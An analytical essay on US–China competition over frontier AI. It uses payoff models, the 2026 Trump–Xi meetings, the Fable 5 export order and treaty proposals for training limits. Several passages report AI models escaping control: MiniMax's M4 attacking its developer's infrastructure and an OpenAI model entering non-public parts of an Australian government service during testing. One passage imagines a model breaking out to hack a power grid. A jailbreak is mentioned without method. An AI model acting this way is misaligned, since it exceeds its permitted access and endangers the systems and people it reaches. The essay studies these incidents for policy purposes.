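Suppose the two governments each decide, without knowing the other's choice, whether to restrict frontier training or let it continue. Each outcome has an illustrative score for each government, with higher scores being better. If both restrict, each gets 3, because both are safer and neither falls behind. If both continue, each gets 1. If only one restricts, it gets 0 and its rival, which takes the lead, gets 4.

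A government with these payoffs does better by continuing, whatever its rival does. Continuing gets it 4 instead of 3 if the rival restricts, and 1 instead of 0 if the rival continues. Both governments therefore continue and get 1 each, though each would get 3 if both restricted. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. More trust would not help, because a government that was certain that its rival would restrict would still do better by continuing.

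A government racing alone gets a payoff of 4 only if it can safely enjoy its lead. But a model that escaped human control would also endanger the country that built it. Suppose this risk cuts the lone racer's payoff from 4 to 2 and leaves the other payoffs unchanged.

| A government's choice | Payoff if its rival restricts | Payoff if its rival continues |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict | 3 | 0 |
| Continue, with little accident risk | 4 | 1 |
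| Continue, with serious accident risk | 2 | 1 |

With serious accident risk, the better choice depends on p, the probability that the rival restricts:

restricting: 3 × p + 0 × (1 − p) = 3p

continuing: 2 × p + 1 × (1 − p) = 1 + p

Restricting is the better choice when 3p is greater than 1 + p, or when p is above 50%. At 60%, a government can expect 1.8 from restricting and 1.6 from continuing. At 40%, it can expect 1.2 from restricting and 1.4 from continuing. This is a stag hunt, named after hunters who can catch a stag together but only a hare alone. Neither government gains by breaking the deal once both restrict, but they could also stay stuck continuing, even though both know the danger, because neither gains by stopping first.

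The 50% threshold depends on the size of the accident risk. If the risk reduces the lone racer's payoff of 4 by d, restricting is the better choice when p is above 1/d. A reduction of 3 lowers the threshold to about 33%. A reduction of 1 or less leaves the government in the prisoner's dilemma, however much it trusts its rival.

An American accident could hurt China even if China had stopped training. If the accident does China the same harm, say 2, whether or not China is also racing, both payoffs in the right-hand column fall by 2. The difference between them stays the same, and so does the 50% threshold. But if having a second racer raised the risk enough that joining the race added more than 1 to China's own expected loss, China would do better to restrict even while the United States continued.

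Which game the governments are in depends mainly on how likely a severe accident is and how much a lead is worth. If a lead of a few months brought lasting military superiority, the lone racer's payoff might be 10 instead of 4, and the expected loss from an accident would have to exceed 7 before restricting could ever be the better choice. If the follower can catch up within half a year through distillation, a lead is worth much less. Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, makes this harder to judge because it could increase both the value of a lead and the danger of an accident.

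Governments also make this choice repeatedly. Suppose each restricts for as long as the other does, and returns to racing permanently after a breach. Even in the prisoner's dilemma, a cheater then gains 1 in the round when it cheats and loses 2 in every later round. This deters cheating only if the other side notices the breach fairly soon, which is why treaty designs emphasize verification so heavily. The lead from a single round must also be small enough that retaliation still matters.

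### Six weeks, fourteen days and a condition

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay saying that leading laboratories "must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". Elon Musk replied within hours that Amodei was right, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would take similar steps, according to Global Times' *GT Economic Investigates* (2026). A few days earlier the researcher Jacob Coxon had left Anthropic and the industry, accusing Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". More than 1,000 AI workers also petitioned the US government, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (2026).

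The companies took longer to change their practices. OpenAI said on 18 November that it had paused some internal model training to meet its safety standards, as 刘 reports. On 30 November Amodei proposed considering a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. Anthropic moved the pre-training of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks according to the Korean news site iNews24 (2026). It also said it would wait 14 days before using a new model to help build the next one.

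These steps count against the strictest version of the race argument, because companies delayed training without any promise from China. But the sacrifice was small. If Liang Wenfeng is right that China is 6 to 18 months behind, a six-week delay would use up between a twelfth and a quarter of the American lead. A company with a lead can give up some of it for safety and still be ahead. The companies also did not commit to a limit on training compute, and a laboratory could use the six weeks to prepare a larger run.

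In a post on 6 December, Amodei opposed a pause by the American industry alone but said he would support a "truly global, verifiable pause that included China". He thought the chances of achieving this were very low, and those of sustaining it even lower, but wrote that "we should try", according to The News International's *Anthropic CEO’s global AI pause proposal draws response from China* (2026). He estimated that a global pause could give safety researchers at least an extra year or two, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026). By Liang's estimate, American companies could lose their entire lead if they alone paused for that long.

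Amodei's position fits a stag hunt in which p is very low. Unlike a player in a prisoner's dilemma, he would restrict if China did, but he doesn't expect China to do so. President Trump rejected the calls for a pause, arguing that restrictions would give China an edge. He may see a prisoner's dilemma, or he may also see a stag hunt and put p below 50%. We can't tell which from his refusal, because a government should continue in both cases. His response to a credible Chinese offer would be better evidence.

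Amodei thought a different kind of slowdown was more realistic. Democracies would tighten security and export controls, which would hold China back, while Beijing would limit its own AI because the technology could threaten the Chinese Communist Party. According to iNews24, he also wanted a crackdown on distillation and international talks on limiting military uses of AI, such as biological weapons. The controls might protect the American lead long enough for American companies to slow down. But they reduce what China can train without giving Beijing any reason to think that the United States would also hold back, so they may well lower Beijing's estimate of p.

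### Replies from Beijing

Chinese critics focused on this combination of cooperation and containment. The September essay had asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or chip-making equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centres. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry treated the essay as more evidence that Washington wants to dominate AI. Xiang Ligang, a telecoms and technology commentator, said Amodei accepted that pacing AI would eventually require China's cooperation but was openly trying to widen the American lead.

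The foreign ministry was less direct. Its spokesperson Guo Jiakun said on 14 September that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would hamper global AI governance. He was answering a question about Amodei's claim that a Chinese lead would endanger American security, and he did not discuss the merits of slowing down.

Global Times made the most detailed case that the proposal was self-interested. Amodei's essay appeared a day after news that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, hoping to raise $100 billion at a valuation of about $2 trillion. The company had committed $35 billion to one computing supplier, $45 billion to another and more than $100 billion to Amazon over ten years. Zhang Xiaorong, who directs a technology research institute in Beijing, said the front-runners wanted to "convert short-term tech leads into lasting institutional barriers". Liu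 Dian of Fudan University argued that established companies could absorb the cost of audits and safety tests, while smaller ones would struggle. Some Americans agreed, including David Sacks, a former White House AI official, who called the proposal "a regulatory capture", meaning that an industry obtains rules that serve its own interests.

The newspaper was right in September that Anthropic had not slowed its own work. That is no longer true, but the company announced its delay less than three weeks after its shares began trading on 19 November, when it already had the investors' money. The charge about chips is stronger, because Anthropic would gain from export controls on its competitors even if AI posed no unusual danger. Still, the controls could be needed even if Anthropic profits from them. Chinese laboratories would also benefit if everyone dismissed the danger, so commercial motives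 on either side are a poor guide to the size of the accident risk.

Mao Ning, another foreign ministry spokesperson, gave a more conciliatory reply to Amodei's December post. She said governments must judge how much to regulate AI and "promptly improve measures to prevent it from getting out of control", and called for a global framework based on broad consensus. She thus accepted that AI might escape control, the concern behind the stag hunt. But she neither accepted nor rejected a pause, and did not say what Beijing would want from Washington in return for one.

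The same day, Global Times ran a commentary with a headline saying Amodei's call was "about self-interest, not safety". Its news report, by Ma, was more mixed. Liu Wei, who directs a human-machine interaction laboratory at the Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, accused Amodei of applying zero-sum logic to risks that face all of humanity. He also said that growth in AI's capabilities must come with constraints at some level, and praised Chinese companies for setting stricter conditions on release. Another analyst agreed that people should take the risks seriously but wanted cooperation based on equality and mutual trust.

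Other Chinese researchers had shared the concern well before September. Zhou Hui had proposed his "safety valve" for superintelligent systems, and he and Zhang Linghan had asked for more caution with frontier models. Beijing could act on these ideas without waiting for Washington, but it hasn't. This is some evidence that the leadership either thinks the accident risk is small or fears falling further behind, though a government that had not made up its mind would behave the same way.

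The Chinese replies suggest that a large part of the problem was that the proposal came from Anthropic. Xiao Qian, who studies AI governance at Tsinghua University, noted that Chinese open-source models compete with Anthropic. A Chinese official who believed in the danger could still reasonably doubt a proposal from a competitor that also wanted to cut off China's access to chips. The same proposal from the US government, without new chip controls, would be a much better test of Beijing's willingness to agree.

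### The June order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026, the US government cut off foreign access to Anthropic's best models, which is the strongest evidence that rivalry can also produce restrictions. Ten days earlier, Trump had ordered officials to design a voluntary scheme in which developers could give federal agencies up to 30 days of access to a model before its release. According to Hogue-Spears, in *China’s “Mythos moment” is coming. Its release gate is already built*, the order did not authorise mandatory licences.

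Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. On 12 June, the Commerce Department sent it a letter barring any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from accessing them inside or outside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

The letter gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak for Fable 5. According to Reddie's *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026), an Amazon researcher had found the jailbreak, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the government about it. Officials feared that it could enable cyberattacks.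 Anthropic replied that the demonstration had found only a few minor vulnerabilities, all already known, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak.

The Commerce Department imposed the ban through an "is informed" letter, a private notice to a company that it immediately needs a licence for a particular export. The department has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict exports of chips and chip-making equipment to China, according to Just Security, a legal journal. In this case it cited a rule on military intelligence in a group of countries that includes China and Russia, and a provision of the Export Control Reform Act on interim controls for emerging technology. But the ban covered people from every country, so a British hospital or a Japanese bank also lost access.

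Lawyers disagreed about whether the department had this power. US law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner in the US as an export to that person's home country. Lawfare said these rules gave the order at least a plausible legal framework. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* was more doubtful, because a Fable user receives answers to prompts but never sees the model's weights or code. The department had earlier classed cloud computing as a service outside the export rules.

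Officials could have answered that distillation makes giving access to a model close to transferring it. Harvard Law Review counters that the rules on ordinary software don't treat giving a foreigner in the United States the machine-readable version of a program as an export, even though a skilled engineer can laboriously work out the original code from it. On 23 June a customer sued over the order, which the government withdrew a week later.

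On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick restored access to Mythos 5 for a list of trusted companies and agencies, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's foreign employees. Miller (2026) reports in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* that the department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June after reviewing the security concerns. The controls had lasted 18 days. General access to Fable began to return on 1 July, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*.

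It is debatable how much of this was about China. The tool came from the chip controls, and the worry about distillation is largely about Chinese laboratories. But Anthropic did not offer its models in China, and the immediate trigger was a jailbreak that a criminal in any country could have used. The administration had also been in conflict with Anthropic, which it had tried to brand a "supply chain risk" earlier in the year. When OpenAI was about to release GPT-5.6 later in June, officials only asked it to start with trusted partners, and the general release followed on 9 July. Rivalry probably made the order easier to write and justify, but it does not fully explain it.

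The order did not limit training. Anthropic could have started a run of any size on 13 June, although losing access to the new models may have slowed its foreign researchers for two weeks. In terms of the game, the government was still choosing to continue. It tried to stop foreigners from using the results of American training, which protects a lead. Restricting training would have given up some of that lead.

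Chinese companies gained from the ban almost at once. Shares in Zhipu rose more than 30% the following Monday, after it released an open model, GLM-5.2, and said frontier intelligence should not be "subject to withdrawal by a handful of rules". *Anthropic’s Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI* (Gordon, 2026) quotes Paul Triolo as saying that no government had previously ordered a developer to restrict a model by nationality. Triolo expected companies and governments to consider alternatives, including capable Chinese open models. Even a restriction on access can therefore help a rival that doesn't match it, which may be one reason Washington dropped the ban so quickly.

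China's October draft of export controls does not cover API use, which the Commerce Department had treated as an export. But both governments were trying to control who gets a finished model. In July, Hogue-Spears expected Beijing to test its first model with such dangerous capabilities with agencies and trusted institutions, and then offer the public a reduced version. MiniMax did something similar with M4 in December, apparently on its own initiative. Hogue-Spears saw little evidence that Beijing would halt development.

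### Leniency as a growth strategy

The race argument also predicts that a government that is behind will regulate its own companies lightly. The legal scholar Angela Zhang, in *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, argued in early 2024 that China was doing this. On her account, the Interim Measures and the local AI laws of that period gave the public little protection. Their main effect was to signal to companies, investors and local officials that Beijing wanted the industry to grow, and to coordinate their efforts. She thought this leniency could give Chinese companies a short-term advantage over American and European ones.

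Zhang's explanation is partly economic and partly about rivalry. The Chinese state invests in AI companies, supplies them with data and buys their products, so strict rules would hurt its own projects. The economy had weakened in 2023, and officials wanted to restore business confidence. American chip controls intensified the competition, which further reduced the incentive to regulate strictly. In the payoff model, a government in this position sees a large gain from continuing and gives less weight to accidents. Zhang also warned that rules could fall behind the technology, which could lead to accidents or even disasters.

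The obvious reply is that a government that cared only about growth would hardly have made companies pass a security assessment before launch. Zhang lists most of the supporting facts. China regulated recommendation algorithms in late 2021 and deepfakes in early 2023, and in April 2023 it became the first country to propose comprehensive rules for generative AI. Regulators also stopped Tencent and Ant Group from building ChatGPT into their platforms, and Apple removed more than 100 chatbot apps from its Chinese store on official orders. The United States had no comparable national rules for chatbots.

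The reply answers any claim that China leaves AI alone, but it has little bearing on frontier training, because the early rules concern what the public can see and use. The United States acted first on training, with Biden's 2023 reporting rule. After Trump repealed it, neither country had a national reporting rule for training. The softening of the 2023 draft and the automatic licence for open models in the 2026 export draft both fit Zhang's account well. But officials could also have been lenient because they knew too little about frontier models to write good rules for them.

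Such leniency can end abruptly. Between 2020 and 2022 Beijing penalized its largest technology companies unusually quickly, and accepted the damage to investors' confidence. Zhang explained that Beijing had treated AI mildly partly because AI's harms had not yet threatened social or political stability. Her account gives some support to Amodei's idea that Beijing might restrict AI to protect the party.

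Judging by the past, though, officials who feared a chatbot's influence would restrict the chatbot. In 2018 they had the news app Toutiao temporarily removed from app stores over its content. Its owner, ByteDance, had to add human oversight to its algorithms, but officials did not need to limit what the company could develop. A serious accident inside a laboratory would be different, because controls on content and access would come too late to prevent another. MiniMax's M4 attacked the company's own infrastructure before launch, and the only known response so far has come from MiniMax.

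## The Trump–Xi meetings of 2026

The United States and China had held one round of government talks on AI before 2026. Officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024 to discuss the technology's risks and how the world should govern it. That November, at a summit in Peru, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. There was no second round of talks because the new Trump administration did not pursue it, according to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026).

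Julian Gewirtz, who was senior director for China on Biden's National Security Council, says in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* that Chinese officials initially gave the idea of AI talks a "cold shoulder", partly because they resented American export controls. He says they changed their minds when they saw that the world expected the two countries to lead and that talking had little downside. If Gewirtz is right, China's presence at such talks is only weak evidence that it would accept limits.

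### Beijing in May

By 2025 Washington had become the uninterested side, and Vice President JD Vance and other senior officials openly mocked AI safety. Gewirtz thinks Anthropic's Mythos changed their minds. In the month before the May summit, the company briefed people on what the model could do, and officials realised that dangerous capabilities already existed. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, speaking in the same discussion, thought the push to put AI on the agenda came from the American side. He had heard conflicting accounts of China's reaction to Mythos. Some Chinese officials apparently saw it as one more cybersecurity problem, while others seemed shaken.

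Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the visit covers 200 Boeing aircraft, at least $17 billion a year in farm purchases, and new boards for trade and investment, but it does not mention AI. China's foreign ministry said on 19 May that the two presidents had agreed to launch a government dialogue on AI. The American account came from interviews. Trump said on his way home that he and Xi had "talked about possibly working together for guardrails".

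Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was more specific, telling CNBC on 14 May that the two countries would set up a protocol to keep "non-state actors" from getting hold of the most powerful models. Lawder (2026) reports in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* that Bessent also said it was "of utmost importance" that the United States keep its lead, and that this lead was why Beijing wanted to discuss guardrails. He evidently did not expect the talks to slow American companies.

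Keeping models away from criminals and terrorists is a convenient subject for two rivals to discuss, because neither has to give up building stronger models. Possible measures include better protection for model weights, checks on users, and perhaps restrictions on publishing weights. Restrictions on publishing would hurt China more than the United States, since Chinese laboratories win many of their foreign users through open releases.

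Sheehan and Gewirtz disagreed about how far Beijing shares this worry. Sheehan suggested that Chinese officials fear the American government much more than foreign terrorists, so American warnings about terrorists with biological weapons have less effect on them. Gewirtz replied that the Communist Party feels under siege from every direction. He thought Chinese officials had worried less about AI-assisted weapons because they doubted that AI added much to existing dangers, and that this assumption might be changing. The October export draft gives his view some support, because the commerce ministry's spokesperson justified it partly by citing the danger from "non-state actors". But the ministry also takes part in the talks with Washington, so the spokesperson may simply have borrowed a phrase that Americans like.

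Meanwhile, Washington was offering China more compute. During the summit, Reuters reported that the Commerce Department had approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to about ten Chinese companies, up to 75,000 each. The H200 has about the same peak speed as the H100, so a company that received its full allowance could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about a month. Nvidia had delivered none of these chips by 25 May, when Fudan University published its analysis, and in November Bessent said that Chinese companies had ordered few. Still, neither government treated the supply of training compute as something the safety talks might limit.

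### Washington in September

Over the summer, former American officials argued that the talks would serve US security because Washington could learn about China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities (Chow 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). This is a good reason for the United States to attend even if it never wants a joint limit, but also a reason for Chinese officials to be careful about what they share.

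Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in Manhattan on 20 September and proposed that each government alert the other to AI incidents that threaten national security. The Americans kept chip export controls out of the discussion, and Beijing did not immediately say whether it accepted the proposal (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026). Four days later, China's commerce ministry called the AI talks the two countries' first dialogue on AI under their economic and trade consultation mechanism (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

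Xi made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September, and this time both governments published what they had agreed on AI. The Chinese version is the seventh item in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). It establishes a communication channel for AI incidents and a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November.

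The White House text is nearly identical but calls the forum the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and covers "SI incidents". Trump dislikes the name "AI" and uses "super intelligence" for the technology in general, as ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) explains. The American wording therefore doesn't show that the presidents agreed to discuss superintelligence as AI researchers usually define it, a system far more capable than any human.

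The White House said that the two leaders had agreed on the new term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The Chinese government's text still used "AI" throughout, as did Xinhua's account of the next meeting, so only one side reported this agreement. The disagreement over the name is harmless while officials only exchange views, but a treaty would need one definition, in both languages, of the systems it covered.

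The summit brought no major breakthrough, though analysts told CBS News that the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating. Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. China was warmer in public and called the dialogue an "important pathway", according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026).

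Chinese commentators were more suspicious of American motives. Asia Times (2026) reported before the visit that state media and other commentators thought Washington had asked for AI talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand. They pointed to the AI partnerships that China had formed with 28 countries in July. Their explanation is doubtful, since Bessent had said in May that China was substantially behind, and the Mythos briefings better explain Washington's change of mind. But the commentators also predicted that the United States would further tighten its controls on Chinese AI, which it did within two months.

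### Shenzhen in November

Bessent set out what he expected from the third meeting in a speech in New York on 10 November. He said the two sides would exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment "firmly in command", according to ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He added that the countries' interests "will not always coincide". ChinaTechNews' *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) points out that the dialogue he described included no commitment to slow development.

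Trump and Xi met on 19 November, three days after Washington had restricted China's access to rented chips abroad. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination on AI safety and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". Xinhua's account of Trump's reply does not mention AI.

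Trump told NBC that both leaders had a strong interest in the subject and thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but that they "didn't get into the definition". BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026) presents this as an agreement in its headline, but Trump described a shared opinion, and Xinhua reported no agreement on guardrails.

The same day, Trump told the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen that the United States opposed global regulation of AI (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)). He said he would not allow strong rules meant to control or suppress the technology. The two positions are compatible, since two countries could agree on a few basic precautions without a global regulator. But a cap on training compute is a strong rule, and Trump gave no sign that he would make an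 exception for one negotiated with China.

On 20 November, Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Such an agreement would go well beyond the 2024 statement, which concerned only nuclear weapons. Xinhua's report of the meeting does not mention it, and AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) attributes it to Bessent alone.

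His wording also varied, from "any military decisions" at one point to "major" actions or operations at others. A ship's defence system that fires automatically at incoming missiles would break the first version of the rule but probably not the second. It is also unclear how much a human would have to do. An officer who approves a list of 50 targets in ten seconds is involved but has little control. The rule covers only how AI is used, so an army could follow it while training models of any size.

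| Meeting | Confirmed by both governments | Reported by one side only | Inferred by the press or commentators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | They would begin talks on AI | A protocol against non-state actors (Bessent) | Mythos had changed Washington's attitude |
| Washington, September | An AI dialogue, with another exchange due in November; a channel for incidents | Agreement to call the technology "super intelligence" (White House) | Washington wanted talks because it feared losing its lead |
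| Shenzhen, November | The presidents discussed AI | Interest in "minimum guardrails" (Trump); humans involved in military decisions (Bessent) | The presidents had agreed to establish guardrails |

The governments' published statements on AI from these meetings contain nothing about training runs, compute thresholds or licences for AI development. The closest either side came was Bessent's plan to compare methods of testing models before release. Such testing could delay a launch but would not affect a model that a laboratory trained and kept for itself.

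### The dialogue and the incident channel

Bessent leads the talks for the United States, and He Lifeng has been his counterpart. Both also lead their countries' trade negotiations. Bessent has the role partly because David Sacks left his post as White House AI adviser in March. The two men meet often and have their presidents' attention, and if Washington ever wanted to trade chips for safety commitments, they could negotiate both. But a quarrel over tariffs could also delay the safety work, and trade officials would need help from specialists to compare tests for dangerous capabilities.

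The dialogue has met at least once, counting the September session, as the Chinese commerce ministry does. The next exchange was due in November, but the governments had not announced a date by 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), and neither appears to have announced since then that it took place. The presidents' conversation in Shenzhen might count as the exchange, but nobody has said so publicly.

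Neither government has said who will staff the incident channel, which incidents each side must report, or how the other should respond to an alert. In a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article summarised by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche compares the channel with the crisis contacts between Washington and Moscow during the Cold War. He warns that without shared criteria, one country might mistake a technical accident for an attack.

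Suppose an unreleased American model escapes its test environment and breaks into a Chinese power company's network. Chinese investigators trace the intrusion to servers in the United States and might reasonably suspect the American government. A prompt alert from Washington could prevent a dangerous response, but Washington would have to admit that an American company had caused the break-in and reveal that the company had a model capable of it. Either government in this position would be tempted to wait until it was sure the other had noticed.

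Two incidents show how hard it would be to decide what to report. OpenAI said that in June 2026 one of its models had entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for health insurance statistics during an internal training and evaluation exercise. The incident involved no Chinese systems and, as far as OpenAI could tell, no patient records. MiniMax's M4 attacked the company's own infrastructure before launch. Neither incident clearly threatened the other country's national security, the test in Bessent's original proposal, but knowing about both would be very useful to anyone trying to prevent similar incidents.

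A government can also pass on only what its companies tell it. California already requires large developers to report critical incidents, and New York will from January, but these reports go to state authorities. In China, the generative AI rules exempt models that a company does not offer to the public, so a laboratory may have no AI-specific duty to report an accident during training. If the two governments took the channel seriously, each would probably need a national rule requiring laboratories to report such accidents quickly. The channel therefore has the best chance, of everything the presidents agreed in 2026, of leading to rules that cover models before release.

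Exchanging test methods raises another problem, which Sheehan described in May. Developers can use a test of a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks to train that ability. If American evaluators handed over 500 realistic hacking tasks with solutions, a Chinese laboratory could use them to make its model better at hacking. Sheehan thought the two sides could still share fairly general information about how they test. He considered this worthwhile for the United States because Chinese laboratories tested much less for frontier risks, and a dangerous Chinese model could hurt Americans. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution likewise told EconoTimes that cooperation might begin with limited technical exchanges that reveal nothing sensitive.

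Chinese experts mostly hope for a long process. Fudan University's analysis described the prospects for cooperation as promising in the long term but the May meeting as unlikely to settle existing differences. According to the analysis, the meeting's value lay in a shared understanding of "bottom lines" and continued dialogue, and chips were the most easily verified test of both sides' sincerity in the AI talks. By that test the autumn went badly, since the Americans first kept chips out of the talks and then tightened the controls. In interviews for *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026), experts saw room for cooperation on shared weaknesses such as cybersecurity, despite mistrust and American accusations of AI theft.

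### A first step or cheap talk

People who see these meetings as a first step towards limits can point to changes in less than two years. In early 2025 the US government wouldn't discuss AI safety with China. By November 2026 the two governments had agreed on a standing dialogue and an incident channel, and both presidents had publicly supported some kind of safeguard. The talks also survived the chip restrictions of 16 November, which Beijing could have used as a reason to drop AI from the agenda. The two countries could hardly negotiate a limit on training before their officials agreed on what to test and what counts as an accident.

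The Cold War offers limited support for this view. Washington and Moscow agreed to set up their hotline in June 1963 and signed a treaty banning all but underground nuclear tests less than two months later. However, the Cuban missile crisis had pushed them towards both, so the hotline may not have led to the treaty. They did not agree to limit their long-range missiles until 1972.

The opposing view is that the meetings were cheap talk, which in game theory means messages that bind no one and don't directly change the payoffs. Cheap talk can't solve a prisoner's dilemma, but it might help in a stag hunt, where each side's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. With the illustrative payoffs used earlier for a serious accident risk, restricting training is the better choice for a government only if it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to do the same. If friendly meetings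 raised Washington's estimate from 40% to 55%, restricting would become slightly better, with an expected payoff of 1.65 against 1.55 for continuing.

But a government should be wary of raising its estimate because of words alone. With the same payoffs, a government that intends to continue gets 2 if its rival restricts and 1 if its rival also continues. It therefore gains from persuading its rival to restrict, and would talk about safety as warmly as a government that meant it. Actions that require a sacrifice are more informative, because a government that did not mean to restrict would be less willing to take them.

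The two governments took few steps towards restraint in 2026 that required sacrifice. The United States gave up nothing in the dialogue and restricted China's compute instead of its own. Xi asked for coordination on safety, but Trump was publicly rejecting strong rules at the time, so Xi ran little risk that Washington would respond by proposing a cap, and we don't know how he would have answered such a proposal.

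The dialogue also depends heavily on Trump and Xi themselves. Bessent said in his November speech that their relationship now defined relations between the two countries, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026). The Geneva talks lapsed when one of the presidents behind them left office, and this dialogue could lapse when Trump or Xi does. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expected the new chip curbs, an unfinished tariff deal and political change in Washington to strain relations well before then.

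So far, the evidence fits cheap talk better, at least on limits to training. The channel is still worth having, because preventing one misunderstanding over an escaped model would justify the cost of running it many times over. Using it could also become a costly signal. If Beijing had told Washington about M4's escape before MiniMax made it public, or if Washington had given Beijing a full account of the Australian intrusion, the disclosure would have been evidence of good faith that no summit could provide. Trump and Xi are due to meet for the fourth time in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. If they announced who answers the channel and which incidents they must report, that would be a modest advance on another promise to talk.

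## Proposals for joint limits on training

Neither the US nor the Chinese government appears to have published a proposal for a joint limit on training, so the detailed designs come from researchers and campaign groups. They range from a ban on all new frontier models to shared tests and accident reports. A strict limit would do more to prevent the development of a dangerous model, but each country would need to see much more of the other's data centres to trust that the other was complying.

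### Bans and licences

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the American institute that wants an international halt, has written the strictest detailed proposal. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty that would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the data centre, and smaller runs would need no permission. Companies could keep running their existing models, but could not train them further with more than 10^23 FLOP.

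The treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP would stop frontier development in both countries. Training DeepSeek's V4-Pro took an estimated 9.4 × 10^24 FLOP, more than nine times the limit, so the treaty would bind Chinese laboratories immediately, whereas a cap of 10^26 FLOP might not.

Before a run that needed approval, the developer would show inspectors its code and data and estimate the compute. It could use only training methods on an approved list. A technical body could examine the model during training and pause the run if the model showed worrying abilities. The United States and China would at first be the only members of the council above this body, and each would have a veto.

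A country that broke the rules could face sanctions or have to give up AI hardware. Given credible evidence that it was trying to build superintelligence, other members could sabotage its data centres or, as a last resort, destroy them with military force. Members would agree in advance not to retaliate. Washington and Beijing seem very unlikely to accept that condition for attacks on their own territory, so in practice the threat would mostly apply to smaller countries.

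The figure of 10^24 is older than MIRI's treaty. *Taking control* (2023) recommended it as a starting point for a global ban, with a possible exception for a secure multinational laboratory. Miotti (2023) also drafted a treaty around a worldwide ceiling, in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given ability falls by two-thirds each year, so keeping the threshold the same for two years made the proposed ban considerably looser.

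Other designs would license large training runs. *A Narrow Path*, a plan linked to the campaign group ControlAI, aims to prevent superintelligence for 20 years, with national laws first and international institutions to keep them from collapsing. ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a policy brief, gives figures for a licensing system:

- A developer would need a training licence for any model above 10^25 FLOP, and would have to submit plans for reducing risks and shutting the model down.
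- A cloud company or data centre would need a compute licence above 10^17 FLOP per second, the peak speed of about 100 H100s. It would have to track its hardware and check who its customers are.
- A company building on a licensed model would need an application licence, which the regulator would grant automatically unless the product made the model significantly more capable.

Some abilities, including escaping from a test environment and improving other AI systems, would be illegal in an AI system of any size. The regulator could withdraw a developer's licences, delete its AI systems and pursue criminal charges.

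A licence is more flexible than a ban, because a regulator could allow a run of 10^26 FLOP if the developer had a convincing safety plan. That flexibility also makes a licence weaker as a joint limit. If the American regulator approved nearly every application, Beijing would have little reason to refuse its own companies. The two countries would need a common standard for refusing applications, or a right to review each other's decisions. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), which reviews treaty proposals made since 2023, comes closer to such a standard by recommending rigorous oversight above a compute threshold, with audits of the models, the developer's information security and its governance.

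### Red lines and accident reports

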